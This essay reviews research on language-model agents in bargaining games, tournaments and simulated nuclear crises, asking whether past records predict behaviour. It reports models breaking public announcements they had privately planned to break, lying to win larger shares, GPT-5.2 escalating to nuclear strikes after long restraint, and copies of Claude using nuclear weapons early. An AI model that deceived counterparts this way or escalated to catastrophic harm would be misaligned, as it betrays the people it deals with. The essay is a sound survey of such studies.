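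The earlier example shows how this could reverse a ranking. In it, firm agents demand 60% of the pie and flexible agents give way to them.

| Share of firm agents | Average for a firm agent | Average for a flexible agent |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| 20% | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

A firm agent would win the first tournament. If half of the users then switched to firm agents, a flexible agent would win the next one, although neither kind of agent had changed. The share of firm agents would settle at 20%, where no user gains by switching.

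In *Measuring Competition and Cooperation in LLM Bargaining*, Smithline, Mascioli and colleagues apply this kind of analysis to language models that negotiate over how to divide a set of items. They treat the choice of a model as a move in a larger game, estimate how well each model does against the others, and then look for an equilibrium mix of models. A model's regret is the amount a user would lose by choosing it instead of the best reply to that mix.

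Regret is better than average score for judging whether success will last, because it accounts for the opponents that would remain after users adapted. However, it treats each model's way of bargaining as fixed. An agent that learned to exploit a particular rival during their negotiations would be a new entry in the game and could change the equilibrium again.

*Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025) also studies which agents would survive competition. The models write programs that play for them, and the programs can read each other's code. The experiment starts with equal numbers of three kinds of agent: those that simply maximise their own payoff, those that do so cooperatively, and those that do so deceptively. Kinds that earn more become more common in the next generation.

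Cooperative agents did well in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, perhaps because simple programs can succeed there by repaying cooperation with cooperation. In another game, which required planning in space and time, agents that maximised their own payoff came to dominate. No single strategy was best in both games, even though the agents could read the code. The experiment did not include bargaining over a fixed pie, where two programs might each demand more than half.

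### A record of restraint that misled opponents

The clearest case of a misleading record comes from simulated nuclear crises. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reports 21 games in which two models played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 329 turns. On every turn, each model predicted its opponent's next move, publicly announced its intentions and privately chose an action, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Both sides chose their actions simultaneously.

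Some scenarios had a deadline, after which the side that was behind would lose. Excluding games that models played against themselves, the models' records in these scenarios were completely different from their records in scenarios without a deadline.

| Model | Wins and losses without a deadline | Wins and losses with a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0–4 | 6–2 |
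| Gemini 3 Flash | 1–3 | 3–5 |

Claude beat GPT-5.2 in all three of their games without a deadline and lost all three with one. If the two had been evenly matched in every game, a complete reversal like this would happen about 3% of the time. The effect of the deadline is uncertain, because this was the most striking result among three pairings and the scenarios also differed in other ways.

GPT-5.2 was usually restrained at first, and its opponents came to expect this. In one game with a 12-turn limit, Claude was well ahead on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had earlier made a nuclear threat without following through, and Claude wrote that GPT-5.2's "resolve may be cracking." GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear strike, which Claude had not predicted, and won.

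In another game, GPT-5.2 showed restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini noted the gap between GPT-5.2's threats and its actions. On turn 19, Gemini predicted a large conventional attack, but GPT-5.2 chose an extensive campaign of nuclear strikes. A rule that simulated accidents by occasionally making actions more extreme then turned this into all-out nuclear war. The same rule caused GPT-5.2's only other all-out attack, so these games are evidence that it would escalate sharply, but not that it would choose all-out nuclear war.

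GPT-5.2's earlier conduct predicted its behavior well while it had plenty of time, but poorly when it was about to lose. DiGiovanni gives a similar example, in which Bob's record misleads Alice because the stakes have changed. Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 deliberately built a reputation for restraint to exploit it or simply reacted to the deadline, but its opponents would have been equally mistaken either way.

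In other respects, the models paid too little attention to past behaviour. When Claude took more aggressive actions, it usually went further than it had announced. Its opponents could see this pattern in their records of the game but did not adapt to it. Using an opponent's record properly would sometimes have helped the models.

The crises also give little reason to hope that similar agents will avoid a clash. Two copies of Claude used nuclear weapons by turn 4, and their game ended on turn 7. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear threats and displays. Each model played only one such game against itself, so the difference may be partly due to the scenario. Across all the games, the models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing.

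### Whether models keep to what they announce

Models in Payne's simulation did what they had announced about 70% of the time. Claude and GPT-5.2 were more consistent than Gemini, which did so only half the time. Claude's actions matched its announcements in 84% of cases when it chose low levels of force, but in only 27% when it chose middling levels, where it usually acted more aggressively than it had announced. An opponent who had learned to trust Claude in minor confrontations would have been badly prepared for serious ones.

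In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found an even larger difference between games. They had three frontier models play six games for ten rounds each. In every round, each model privately stated its plan, made a public announcement and then acted. The same model could keep every announcement in one game and break nearly all its announcements in another. In the conditions with the most deception, the models had privately planned more than 90% of these breaks before making the announcement.

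The models also disagreed about whether an announcement was binding or cheap talk, which carries no obligation. This disagreement gave some models higher payoffs from the first round, and the gaps lasted for all ten rounds, even as the models gained experience of each other. A record was therefore informative when the opponents and the game stayed the same, but a model's honesty in one game was a poor guide to its honesty in another.

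*PieArena* provides similar evidence. o4-mini-high had a lie rate of 47% when the parties bargained only over a price and 6% when they had several issues to settle. Models that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share, about 0.6 percentage points more of the pie for a lie rate 20 points higher. Models that seemed more reputable tended to get slightly less. These reputation scores came from the transcripts, and the models could not carry a reputation into their next negotiation.

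*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) studied promises in six games that the models played only once. The researchers assigned each model a public announcement, showed it everyone's announcements and let it choose a final action in private. The models readily broke these promises when they stood to gain. The paper argues that they would probably also break promises they chose themselves. That is plausible, but an agent might treat its own promise differently from one assigned to it.

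These results concern announcements that agents can break without penalty. They are a reason to distrust an AI agent that merely vows never to accept less than 70%, but we can't infer from them how the same agent would use a contract, or a change to its own code, that prevented it from accepting less.

### Which parts of the argument these experiments test

Some experiments come closer to a commitment race. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) has models play the simultaneous demand game for 100 tokens, as well as Chicken and a version of Chicken with a larger penalty for crashing. These games can show how often models make incompatible demands and whether they become more cautious when a clash would be worse. But both players move at the same time, so neither can gain by committing early.

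*Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (2026) studies clashing claims with another game. A model and a person see disks on a board, and each assigns every disk to one of the two players. As in the demand game, neither can commit to a claim in advance or see what the other has claimed. They reach an equilibrium only if they agree on who gets each disk. The human choices come from an earlier study with 93 students.

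In some *GT-HarmBench* (2026) prompts, the other party has signed a legally binding agreement to take a certain action, with independent checks and damages for noncompliance. In others, the other party intends to take the action and has a strong record of keeping its commitments. Comparing a model's responses can show whether it gives more weight to an enforceable commitment than to a good reputation. However, the model only reads about the commitment and cannot make one first.

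Together, these experiments test several parts of the commitment-race argument: whether firm demands win larger shares and cause failed deals, whether models do what they announce, and whether success carries over to new opponents or situations. Experiments in which agents learn to commit voluntarily also show that agents can use binding agreements when everyone has to consent.

None of these studies tests the race itself, because no agent can choose when to make an irrevocable demand. They also don't show whether an agent would avoid looking at its rival's commitments to protect its bargaining position, or whether it would commit before thinking carefully because it expected to be too late otherwise. Past victories should be least reliable as a guide to strength when a model builds up a record over several disputes, new opponents use that record to decide whether to challenge it, and the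 model decides how much more to demand. None of the studies includes this situation. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans to test whether models endorse hasty commitments, which would address a further gap.

A simple experiment could test the race directly. Two AI agents would have ten minutes to divide a pie. During that time, either could lock in a demand for 80% and choose whether to check if the other had committed. If neither could see the other's choice, researchers could compare how often each committed with the rates that the earlier model of the race predicts. They could then let the agents see each other's commitments, and measure whether they checked before committing or hurried to commit.
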